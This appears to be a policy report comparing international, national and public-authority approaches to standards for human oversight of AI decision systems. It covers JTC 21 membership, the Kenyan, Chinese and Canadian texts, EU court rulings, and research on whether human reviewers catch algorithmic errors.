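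The agreement also does not cover the specifications that governments write for their own purchases, which fall under the WTO's procurement rules. If the ministry put the 4-minute rule into its tender for benefits software, a complaint under Article 2.4 would fail for that reason alone.

A supporter of international standards could rightly reply that the cost to the exporter is the same whether the software arrives in a box or over the internet, so the economic argument applies to more cases than the legal one. A government that is unsure whether the legal argument applies to its rule could still follow the notice procedure, since publishing a draft and reading the comments is a small burden compared with losing a dispute.

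### Guidance where a country wants a duty

An international standard might only recommend what a country wants to require, as with ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight. In an identical adoption, the national body keeps every "should". If it changes "should" to "shall" in a sentence such as "The deployer should test whether reviewers notice errors", it has made a technical change, and the adoption is classed as modified.

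The ICC's division of labour offers a way to avoid this problem. The national body could publish the guidance unchanged, and the legislature could pass a law requiring deployers to follow particular clauses. This works well for a clause that describes a specific action, such as testing reviewers with known errors, but badly for one that says the deployer "should consider" how much time reviewers need, because the deployer could comply by writing a memo saying it had done so.

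The country could instead ask SC 42 to write real requirements. Every exporter would then face the same duty, which is the outcome the ICC would most prefer. But the country would have to persuade the other members and probably wait years for the result, and caseworkers would keep clicking "confirm" in the meantime.

Trade law may allow such changes more readily than the ICC does. The agreement's definition of a standard includes guidelines, so an international guidance document about a product could count as a relevant standard under Article 2.4. But a regulation that makes a recommended test compulsory does not obviously contradict the recommendation, so a country could change "should" to "shall" and argue with some confidence that it had still used the international text as its basis.

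## The case for writing national or regional requirements

Changing "should" to "shall" helps only if the international text recommends the right thing. Supporters of national and regional standards doubt that it always can, because the person who oversees an AI system works under one country's law, in its languages and with the staff employers can hire there.

### Law, language and staff

An override button can work the same way everywhere, but the people and institutions around it differ. Suppose an international standard required a radiologist to confirm every AI reading of a chest X-ray. A district hospital takes 400 X-rays a day and has one radiologist, who needs 2 minutes for each:

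400 × 2 = 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours

The hospital would have to stop using the software or let the radiologist confirm its readings without checking them properly. A national standard could instead let clinical officers, who are trained clinicians but not doctors, check the clear readings and pass the doubtful ones to the radiologist. If one in ten were doubtful, the radiologist could spend 6 minutes on each and finish in four hours. Only a local trial could show whether the clinical officers catch enough errors.

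The language of an alert can affect whether an overseer acts in time. The gas operator in the earlier example took 20 seconds to understand an alert and closed the valve with 25 seconds to spare. If the alert were in the operator's second language and took 50 seconds to understand, the operator would close the valve 5 seconds too late.

Laws also differ between countries. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants a person to review a decision before it takes effect. If an international standard also accepted later review, a British office could conform to it and still be making solely automated decisions. A claimant who is refused also needs to know which tribunal hears appeals and the deadline for appealing, and an international committee can't write those details into a standard.

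A supporter of international standards could answer that general wording solves much of this. The phrase "in a language the overseer understands" would be enough for the gas operator. "A qualified reviewer" is less helpful, because somebody still has to decide whether a clinical officer qualifies. The case for national requirements is strongest where they fill gaps that an international committee has to leave, and weaker where they replace international clauses that would have worked.

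### Whose risk the standard addresses

A country might also disagree with an international standard about whom oversight should protect. Suppose the benefits software wrongly refuses 200 people a month, and each loses 600 euros. Ten of them appeal and win, which costs the office 300 euros per case. Enough reviewers to prevent the errors would cost 40,000 euros a month, which is more than the office spends on the appeals but less than the applicants lose.

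The office spends 3,000 euros a month on the appeals, too little to justify hiring reviewers under a risk assessment based on its budget. But the 190 people who do not appeal lose 114,000 euros between them, so an assessment based on harm to claimants would justify hiring the reviewers.

This is the main gap the JRC found when it compared international standards with the AI Act in 2024. It described ISO/IEC's work on AI risk as taking a "very different approach" to what counts as a risk and to whom. An office that follows an international standard can still make fair treatment one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their systems affect people. But the office decides how much weight to give fair treatment, and a legislature may not want to leave that decision to it.

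The JRC also found that international documents often cover the organisation, whereas the Act regulates the system it sells or uses, from the first design to monitoring after sale. Existing international standards also left out many recent systems, including those based on generative AI.

The size of the gap varied by subject. The JRC thought a forthcoming ISO/IEC document on transparency could be a solid foundation, that some existing security controls would apply, and that European drafters could reuse clauses from 42001. But it named no international document to build on for human oversight. It wanted the European standard to set criteria for testing whether oversight measures prevent harm, with people taking part in the tests where necessary. TS 8200 requires much less, since it would accept a second computer program as the controller.

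The JRC's analysis supported a decision that its parent body, the Commission, had already made. But readers can easily check the analysis's central point by looking at whose losses a standard requires an organisation to count.

The JRC expected Europe to adopt some international standards as well as write its own. JTC 21's list of 37 activities included both, and the JRC expected a small set of mostly European documents to contain the main requirements. JTC 21 is still drafting the one on human oversight.

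### Unequal participation in SC 42

Each participating country has one vote on an SC 42 draft, but a working group chooses the structure, the definitions and most of the wording before the vote. Countries with many experts have far more influence in the working group.

China has over 100 experts registered in SC 42, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), written by a European standards expert posted to China. They take part in 13 working, joint and ad hoc groups, or about eight experts per group if spread evenly. A country that can pay for only two experts has to leave some groups uncovered. The Chinese experts may not all be active, but two lead working groups.

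By December 2025, Chinese experts had also led the writing of six published international documents, including TS 8200. This does not make TS 8200 worse, and other countries commented and voted on it. But a country without an expert among the drafters could object to its open definition of a "controller" only after others had written it.

Such a country can still comment on drafts through its mirror committee, as India does. A comment can correct a clause on reviewer training, but it is a poor way to add a new clause on understaffed hospitals.

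Writing a national standard does not fix this. A country with two experts might assign both to the national text and have nobody to send abroad.

### China: borrowed frameworks and national rules

China has plenty of influence in SC 42 but still writes many of its own standards. By December 2025 its AI programme included 344 planned standards, 136 national and 208 for particular sectors. The government issued four of the policy documents behind the programme. The main one also set a target of taking part in at least 20 international standards by 2026.

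GB/T 46347, a standard on AI risk management published in October 2025, is an example of how the national texts use international ones ("GB/T" marks a voluntary national standard). It takes its description of the risk process from the international guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, and adds its own risk grades and a method for calculating a product's risk level. SESEC describes it as "neither an adoption nor a modification".

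Employees of Alibaba Cloud have proposed a similar arrangement for generative AI. They are the main drafters of a national standard on its risks and contribute to a China-led ISO/IEC specification on the same subject. They used the international framework for their draft, but one of them told a meeting in December 2025 that its technical details were unlikely to apply directly in China and would need substantial changes. SESEC's report of the meeting gives no technical example, but it notes that many experts wanted to publish before ISO/IEC did, to establish early rules and gain a first-mover advantage.

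China has so far addressed human supervision of AI through advice. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines on ethics and safety on 19 May 2026. In *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, Mok (2026) summarises them as advice to avoid blind reliance on AI and retain human judgment. The World Internet Conference (2026), an organisation based in China, presents the guidelines as a Chinese approach that emphasises human leadership over AI.

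According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*, the SAC/TC260 guidelines cover automated decisions but create no new rules. They draw on existing law and common industry practice instead of an ISO/IEC text. A caseworker who approved every automated decision without reviewing it would be ignoring the guidelines, but nobody could fail an inspection because of it.

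In June 2026 China's national standards administration scheduled a mandatory standard on the basic security of AI agent applications (国家标准委, 2026). It allowed 18 months for the work, so the standard should be ready around the end of 2027. The drafters are China Mobile, a state electronics standards institute and the national centre for responding to network emergencies. The plan does not include the standard's clauses, so it is not yet clear whether the standard will require a person to approve an agent's payments.

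The plan's column for adopted international standards is blank for all 29 standards, including the agent standard. The other 28 cover products such as heated cigarettes and hedge trimmers, so the blank entry is weak evidence about the agent standard in particular.

### Canada: requirements for smaller organisations

Canada's national standard on ethical AI, CAN/DGSI 101, sets minimum requirements for smaller organisations, typically those with fewer than 500 employees, that use machine learning for automated decisions, according to the OECD's *Ethical Design and Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small and Medium Organizations*. It also covers generative AI.

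The first edition came from the CIO Strategy Council, a non-profit body for chief information officers in the public, private and voluntary sectors. Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* reports that the council consulted more than 100 experts over a year. The current edition is dated 31 December 2024.

The Standards Council of Canada's catalogue entry, *CAN/DGSI 101:2025* (2024), lists three sources that the standard helps organisations follow: the OECD's AI principles, NIST's risk framework and the Canadian government's directive on automated decisions. None of the three is an ISO/IEC standard. The directive matters most for human oversight because it reserves high-impact decisions for a person. It binds only federal institutions, but the standard gives a private lender with 40 employees a way to align with it. The lender does not have to use the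 standard unless a law or contract requires it.

The AI Standards Hub lists a Canadian adoption of the international text TS 8200 alongside the national standard. This division of labour is sensible because the engineering needed to stop a machine varies little between countries, while a small lender may need simpler procedures than a multinational bank.

### Kenya: one code from many sources

Kenya put nearly all its requirements into a single draft, the Kenya Bureau of Standards' *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of Practice for AI Applications* (DKS 3007, 2024). Fourteen organisations sat on the committee, including the airports authority, two universities, the national library service, a sugar company and several local technology firms. None was a large AI developer. The draft relies on seven ISO/IEC documents, including 42001, and acknowledges NIST's risk framework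 and the EU's AI Act.

Its clause on human control has three main parts. Organisations should:

- let human operators review or authorise automated decisions;
- let people opt in or out of automated decisions;
- consider carefully when to delegate a decision to AI, and how the system can hand control back to a person in a way that person can understand.

Much of this section of the Kenyan draft code follows an ISO/IEC report on AI ethics. Its headings, including "human control of technology", closely match the themes in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for that report, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of ethical and societal concerns*. The draft pairs the themes with records an organisation should keep. For human control, these include an oversight plan and a list of the points where a person must intervene. An inspector could ask a bank for that list and check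 a few loans against it.

Kenya's 2024 draft does not specify the language of alerts, the qualifications of reviewers or the body that hears appeals, though a national text could add the most on these subjects. Musumba's *Validation of DKS 3007 Code of Practice for Artificial Intelligence* describes the code as both globally competitive and "locally relevant", but the draft's clearest local content is a few references to Kenya's data protection law and technology policy.

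The public could comment on Kenya's draft from 8 April to 13 June 2024, according to the Kenya Bureau of Standards' *Cover Letter for Public Review Draft Standards* (2024). That is 66 days, slightly more than the minimum in the WTO's code of practice. Kenya also notified other WTO members of the draft (TBT WTO Indonesia, *G/TBT/N/KEN/1604*). Participants reviewed the comments at a workshop in January 2025, which the British government paid for.

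The bureau planned to have the finished code gazetted in March or April 2025, which would have made it an official Kenya Standard. A Gazette notice in October 2025 declared new standards, but none for AI. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* still describes the code as neither finalised nor gazetted, so it is not binding.

Kenyan policymakers have since become more specific about what they want. Techpoint Africa reports that the government's 2026 draft policy on AI warns that publishing how a system works should not replace explanation, human review or redress. The code mentions ways to challenge AI decisions, but it would not tell someone refused a loan where to go.

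### Local need or local advantage

A government can describe almost any requirement as a response to local conditions. One test of that claim is to ask what would go wrong for the overseer, or for the person affected by the decision, if the country dropped the requirement. The examples below are invented.

| Requirement | What would go wrong without it | What would suggest protection of local suppliers |
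|---|---|---|
| Alerts appear in the overseer's working language | The overseer reacts too late | The authority accepts translations from only one local firm |
| Reviewers hold a national licence | Nobody knows whether they are competent or have legal authority | The authority refuses equivalent foreign training without examining it |
| Refusal letters name the appeal body and the deadline | Claimants miss their chance to appeal | Very little, since any supplier can add the text |
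| Error tests use local case files | Tests miss problems with local names, payslips or dialects | Only a laboratory owned by a competitor may run the tests |
| The software uses a locally developed AI model | Nothing that concerns oversight | The requirement itself |

The first four requirements serve a practical purpose, although a country could apply most of them unfairly. A foreign supplier could meet all four with a translator and some local test data. The last requirement would exclude most foreign suppliers, even if their customers' staff supervised the software well.

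The EU's reason for writing its own standards passes this test. A standard that ignored harm to individuals would leave the benefits claimant unprotected, and European suppliers have to meet the same requirements as foreign ones. Exporters still face the extra cost that the ICC complains about.

China's reasons are more mixed and appear to include industrial policy. An official from the state electronics standards institute told the December 2025 meeting that China was moving towards a "closed-loop" AI industry, in which domestic organisations supply the chips, models and testing. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop the first two parts of a national standard on large AI models.

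National changes to standards are not necessarily protectionist. A Chinese standard on generative AI has to fit Chinese rules on generative AI, and a foreign company can comply with a published standard that it did not help to write. The government has ordered an English version of the mandatory agent standard, which will make it easier for foreign companies to comply. The drafters of the generative AI standard could settle part of the argument by listing the international specifications that do not work in China and explaining why.

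### Cost, thin expertise and outdated texts

National requirements also cost local firms money. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* calls human-in-the-loop safeguards sensible for high-risk systems but warns that complex compliance requirements could hold back new companies. The Standard's opinion article *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill should encourage innovation, not suffocate it* gives the hypothetical example of a university student whose small AI project is subject to rules designed for billion-dollar companies.

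Both were writing about a proposed law, not the bureau's code, but the same worry applies to a long standard. The opinion article's complaint that Kenya might import the burdens of richer economies is an argument against copying foreign requirements. A national standard written for small organisations, as in Canada, would be one answer to it.

The shortage of experts is a harder objection to answer. Kenya's public draft has two annexes labelled C, and its definitions jump from 3.1 to 3.7. The January 2025 workshop may have fixed such slips. A more serious problem is that the conformance clause directs the measures at firms that run general-purpose generative AI, although the code's scope covers any organisation that uses AI. A bank with a simple loan-scoring program could argue that the clause does not cover it.

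The wording of that clause closely follows Canada's 2023 voluntary code for generative AI. Canada wrote the code to cover the period before its AI bill became law, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. The Kenyan draft kept the phrase about applying the measures "in advance of binding regulation", so a Kenyan company would be preparing for rules that another country had planned and never passed. A committee with more time or more lawyers might have noticed that the phrase referred to Canada's plans.

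A small country can adopt international standards and write only the parts that need to be local. Kenya already does this in other fields. In the Kenya Gazette's October notice, *Declaration of Kenya Standards* (2025), every new electrical and computing standard carries an ISO or IEC number, while the standards for ginger paste and prayer mats are Kenya's own. For human oversight, the local part might be a few pages on who may review a decision, what language the review is in, and who hears the appeal. A group of fourteen organisations that includes a library service and an airports authority could probably write those pages well.

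National texts can also go out of date before anyone uses them. The Kenyan draft cites the March 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, which the EU has since amended. The draft also has no clause on AI agents, which now do much of the work that a person would once have approved step by step. A 2026 bill described by EY (2026) would let a new AI commissioner develop codes and standards, which might supersede the bureau's text before it is gazetted.

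International standards also go out of date, as the JRC's complaint about generative AI showed, and SC 42 cannot revise one quickly for a single country. China copes by publishing technical guidance first, testing it in real applications and then deciding whether to turn it into a standard. It is developing nine such documents on AI agents, and after the trials some may become voluntary standards and others mandatory ones. But a supplier designing an agent today cannot tell which of the nine it will eventually have to follow.

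A country can follow international texts and also strengthen its protections for people. In an August 2026 submission on Kenya's draft AI policy, CIPESA, an African digital-rights organisation, called for closer alignment with regional and international frameworks and stronger safeguards for human rights (Kambua, 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*).

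## The case for public authorities deciding instead of standards committees

A committee usually chooses the numbers in a standard, whether a country adopts an international one or writes its own. Critics argue that a private committee dominated by companies should not decide political questions, such as how many wrong refusals a benefits office may send out or how long a claimant may wait for a correction.

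### The price of fewer errors

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 refusals the office proposes each day are wrong. In a trial, reviewers who spend 4 minutes on each case catch 90 of the 100, and reviewers who spend 6 minutes catch 95. Over 250 working days, the longer review would spare 1,250 more people a wrong refusal, but it would take 34 reviewers instead of 23. If each reviewer costs 40,000 euros a year, the 11 extra reviewers cost 440,000 euros, or 352 euros for each wrong refusal they prevent.

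Engineers can measure everything in that calculation and still disagree about whether to pay the 352 euros, because the ministry could spend the money on higher benefits or a new clinic instead. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but not a standards committee, whose members include suppliers that would rather sell software that needs fewer reviewers.

The EU's AI Act leaves several choices of this kind open. For example, Article 9 requires the risk that remains after a provider's precautions to be acceptable, but does not set a level. The European Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, describes JTC 21's task as including "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should work. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack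 both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

A committee might also decline to choose, and write a standard that simply tells each provider to set and document its own acceptable error rate. That would leave the political choice to the provider alone. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, as saying that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes an outcome harder to enforce.

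### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own for the investigation it published in January 2025. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved and a few it found through conference profiles. The resulting list had 143 names.

| Group | People | Share |
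|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The headline figure of 55% is the sum of the first two rows. Corporate Europe Observatory does not explain how it sorted people or describe the last 29. It groups consultants with corporations because consultants do not have to reveal whom they represent, and its sources suspected that large companies pay some of them. That suspicion is reasonable, but a consultant could also be working for a public authority. Without the consultants, the corporate share is well below half.

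A LinkedIn search probably finds too many consultants, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, whereas a civil servant gains little from it. The investigators seem optimistic in seeing no reason to expect bias in who lists a committee seat online.

JTC 21 later ran its own survey through a task group on inclusiveness, which the trade union confederation ETUC chairs. ETUC (2025) reports that the group sent out the questions in March 2025 and that 146 of 195 eligible participants (75%) responded, but cautions that the responses may not be representative. The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that the survey's main result was that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

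That appears to contradict both Corporate Europe Observatory's count and the Commission's earlier position. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of the more than 200 registered experts.

The survey cannot establish whether most of the 195 people surveyed came from outside industry, because 49 of them did not respond. The smallest possible majority from outside industry among the 146 respondents would be 74. In that case, the share among all 195 would be 38% if all 49 nonrespondents worked for companies, and 63% if none did.

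The survey and the LinkedIn search may also categorize experts differently. A self-employed consultant could tick "independent" in the survey but count as a consultancy in the search. The Commission's combined figure does not show how many experts represent people like the benefits claimant. An academic who designs credit-scoring models, for example, is outside industry but does not represent people refused loans.

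The figures for national committees are firmer because some national bodies publish their membership lists. In Britain, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, over half of the members of BSI's AI committee came from industry, and two of the 89 came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. In France, more than half came from industry and 4% from civil society. These committees decide how their countries vote on European standards. The consumer, union, environmental and small-business groups that the EU recognises can join JTC 21's discussions but cannot vote.

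### From seats to influence

A membership count gives every member equal weight, however much each contributes. In a working group of ten suppliers and two trade unionists, if eight suppliers never comment and one unionist brings a tested method for measuring reviewers' errors, the union may end up writing the clause. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and five at most write the standards. Knowing who employs those five would be more informative than knowing who employs the other members.

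Counting seats can also understate a company's influence. One expert described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it turned out they all had the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for text, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting point. A benefits charity is unlikely to have such a policy. These accounts come from interviews with just over ten people, some of them anonymous, so they show how companies can influence standards but don't establish how common this is.

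Better evidence would come from tracing the final wording of a clause, such as one on review time, back to the first draft that contained it, and recording who proposed it, who objected and how the editor answered. Corporate Europe Observatory did not do this in its investigation, and outsiders would struggle to, because JTC 21 keeps its working documents confidential.

An expert who sat on both the international committee and its European counterpart, JTC 21, said that large technology companies pushed hard for the EU to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor for the same subject in JTC 21. Other experts objected that the standard did not fit the AI Act, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line. The argument took more than a year and ended with a European standard, EN 18286.

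The companies with the most resources lost on the main point, which is evidence against the simplest theory of industry control. But the Commission had also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and a national committee with no public authority checking its work might have decided differently.

The same expert blamed lobbying for the many SC 42 documents that contain only recommendations, since requirements cost companies money. That would explain why ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, is guidance. It may also be guidance because research on human-AI interaction was too immature for a standard, as NIST had judged. Only the drafting record could show which reason mattered more.

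### What companies, other groups and the Commission contribute

Companies know what can be built and tested. A ministry might require every override to reach the payment system within one second, unaware that the system processes payments once a night. A supplier would notice the problem immediately. The European Commission calls industry's large share a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and it is right that a committee without suppliers would write requirements that nobody could meet.

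Other groups take an active part. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. Organisations concerned with children's rights, equality and algorithm auditing also take part.

The EU pays some of the cost of taking part in standards work. The European Commission says the EU gives Small Business Standards an average of 1.65 million euros a year, ANEC 1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS 833,000 and ETUC 366,000. Those sums cover standards on every subject, not just AI. Groups also face obstacles other than money. A person from one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months.

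The Commission also checks the drafts. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft for the AI Act and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. For the final review they use a checklist that includes whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests. A requirement to allow "sufficient time" for a review should fail both checks.

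Under another item on the checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not an operator's competence or resources. This could limit what a European standard does for human oversight. A clause telling the benefits office to employ 23 reviewers, for example, would break the rule. The rule can't be absolute, since the Commission cited EN 18286, which is all about how a provider organises its work. But the Act explicitly requires providers to have a quality management system, and it sets no staffing levels for deployers. If those who assess standards against the checklist apply this item strictly, staffing will be left to legislators and regulators, regardless of the merits of standards committees.

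The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard that protects people too weakly, but it accepts that it has no power to interfere in the technical drafting. If JTC 21 required reviewers to catch 90 errors in 100, officials could send the text back but could not change the number to 95. Once the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

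### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

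The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produced them, which Anjinho found hard to reconcile with recent court rulings. In its reply, the Commission acknowledged that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting.

The Commission still rejected the expert-group rules, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that supplies AI systems. That is a good reason not to adopt the rules in full, but a weak reason to reject disclosure, since a consultant could name a client and keep the seat. The Commission also said that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model before the standards groups' membership and work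 could be published. Giving away drafts could plausibly reduce sales, but it is hard to see how publishing a list of members' employers would.

The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that the standards receive a meaningful review before approval, and that the Commission is working to bring in more of civil society. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested several ways to do so.

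The Ombudsman's inquiry examined the Commission's conduct. It did not decide whether JTC 21 has the right mix of members, or whether a committee should choose error rates at all. Defenders of the current system can fairly cite the inquiry as a finding that public control exists, but its suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC because they are private bodies.

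### Two court rulings on harmonised standards

The first of the rulings came from a dispute over crushed stone. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, used the stone under a youth centre in Dublin and blamed it when the building cracked. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret a text that a private body had written. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It also expected the Commission to monitor the drafting in detail.

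If a cited standard on human oversight required "sufficient time" and a claimant and the supplier disagreed about what that meant, a national court could refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. The judges could interpret the phrase, but they would be poorly placed to decide whether 4 minutes or 6 is the better policy.

The second ruling came after the Commission refused a request from two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. In 2024 the Court of Justice decided that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law.

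The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, anyone can now request EN 18286 from the Commission, although DIN still sells the German edition. The draft on human oversight is not yet covered. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the Court took no position on the minutes and participant lists, so it is unclear whether they will ever be covered. The Commission argues that these papers are not law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. A claimant might therefore read a one-minute review rule for free but never learn which company proposed it.

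### Common specifications

The Commission can also write the detailed requirements itself. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, it may issue "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the terms of the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It may do so only if the Official Journal has not cited a suitable standard and is not expected to cite one within a reasonable period. A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard.

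The committee has missed its deadline for standards on human oversight. Whether the European Commission could act now depends on what counts as a reasonable period. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications and preferred to consider guidance to fill the gaps, but it said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

A common specification would make clear who had chosen 90 over 95, but it would not remove industry's influence. Corporate Europe Observatory itself argues that heavy lobbying weakened the AI Act, even though elected politicians wrote it. The Commission would also need test results, many of which suppliers hold.

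Public authorities also have their own interests. The benefits ministry in the example pays the reviewers, so it saves 440,000 euros a year by accepting the lower score. A supplier that wants to sell cheap oversight and a ministry that wants to buy it could agree quickly. If a public authority sets the number, it should be one that does not pay for the oversight, such as parliament or a data protection regulator.

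The authority could set the passing score and the committee could design the test, which would use both kinds of knowledge. For example, Parliament could require reviewers to catch 95 of 100 known errors, and the committee could specify how to prepare the cases and run the trial. But the test's design affects the score. If the committee filled the test with obvious errors, such as a claimant's age entered as 430, almost any reviewer would catch 95. The authority would therefore have to approve the test cases as well as the passing score, and it would need some technical staff of its own to do so.

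### Remedies a national body could copy

A country that keeps its committees can still change who takes part and how much outsiders see.

ETUC complains that trade unions get no financial return for the expertise they contribute to standards. A ministry could fund committee seats for two people from claimants' organisations. If each worked 300 hours on a standard over two years at 60 euros an hour, the two would cost 36,000 euros plus travel, which is less than one reviewer's salary over the same period. The seats should carry a full say in the national position, because the EU-funded groups can speak but not vote, and this guarantees them little. The ministry should also let the organisations choose their own experts, because otherwise it may end up paying for people who already agree with it.

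The British, French and Dutch bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees, so standards can be written without keeping participants' names secret. A useful list of participants would give each person's employer, the employer's parent company and, for consultants, the client. Readers could then see when several apparently separate participants are tied to the same company. Members could agree to publication when they join, which would largely answer the privacy objection.

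After the final vote, the national body could publish each comment, the organisation that made it and the editor's answer, so that researchers could see who proposed a clause. The body can avoid copyright problems by asking for permission to publish when it accepts a comment. Companies might become less willing to share embarrassing test results, so the body could let them withhold trade secrets if they publish a summary.

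If a law requires an office to follow a standard, the staff and claimants should be able to read the standard for free. Standards bodies depend partly on sales, so somebody has to replace that income. If a national body expected to sell 500 copies of the oversight standard at 150 euros each, the government could buy the right to publish it for 75,000 euros, a small part of the cost of the system the standard governs.

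Newsletters and open meetings cost even less. The task group's newsletter on AI standards had just over 100 subscribers in July 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), and has since reached about 500. But a reader who learns of a draft from a newsletter still needs time to respond. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would revise the EU's rules on standardisation to make the process "faster and more accessible", particularly for small firms and start-ups. Those aims can conflict, because shorter deadlines are hardest to meet for groups with few staff, such as a charity with one part-time expert.

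## Whether required overseers catch errors, and how a standard can test it

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these documents give them. This challenges the assumption that an overseer helps, which the arguments for international standards, national standards and decisions by public authorities all share.

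People often accept wrong advice from software, and when they overrule it, the advice was often right. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. An agency usually buys software because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

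Green also argues that a promise of oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks no review by an officer could have made that system fit to use. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their overseers can do the job, and to win public approval, before using an algorithm for important decisions.

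One reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects oversight with fairness, in the sense of accountability and empathy, and traces the link between fairness and human intervention to rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. Even if the software made fewer errors, a claimant whose benefit has stopped may still want someone who can listen, consider a fact the software never had, and answer for the result.

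This is a good reason to have people available for explanations and appeals, but a poor reason to make a caseworker approve 300 refusals a day, because a caseworker with no time to read the file has no time to listen either. It also doesn't address Green's point about blame, because the caseworker who signs the refusal has little control over the software or the workload. So it still matters whether overseers catch errors, and much of Green's evidence is older than today's language models.

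### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would resist an AI system that discriminated (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Most of the team worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back. They used the results to train AI models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" ones left them out.

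The team then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make 12 choices each between two applicants. 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one, which strongly favoured men. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

The professionals who worked alone favoured women. Those who worked with the fair AI did not, and those who worked with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

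The professionals often disagreed with the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. An overseer can disagree with a system often and still pass on its bias if the disagreements don't target its biased recommendations.

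The experiment also shows why "error" needs a definition. The generic models predicted performance with about 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair ones, so an overseer who resisted the discrimination could have lost money. A standard that measures only correct predictions could reward an overseer for going along with discrimination.

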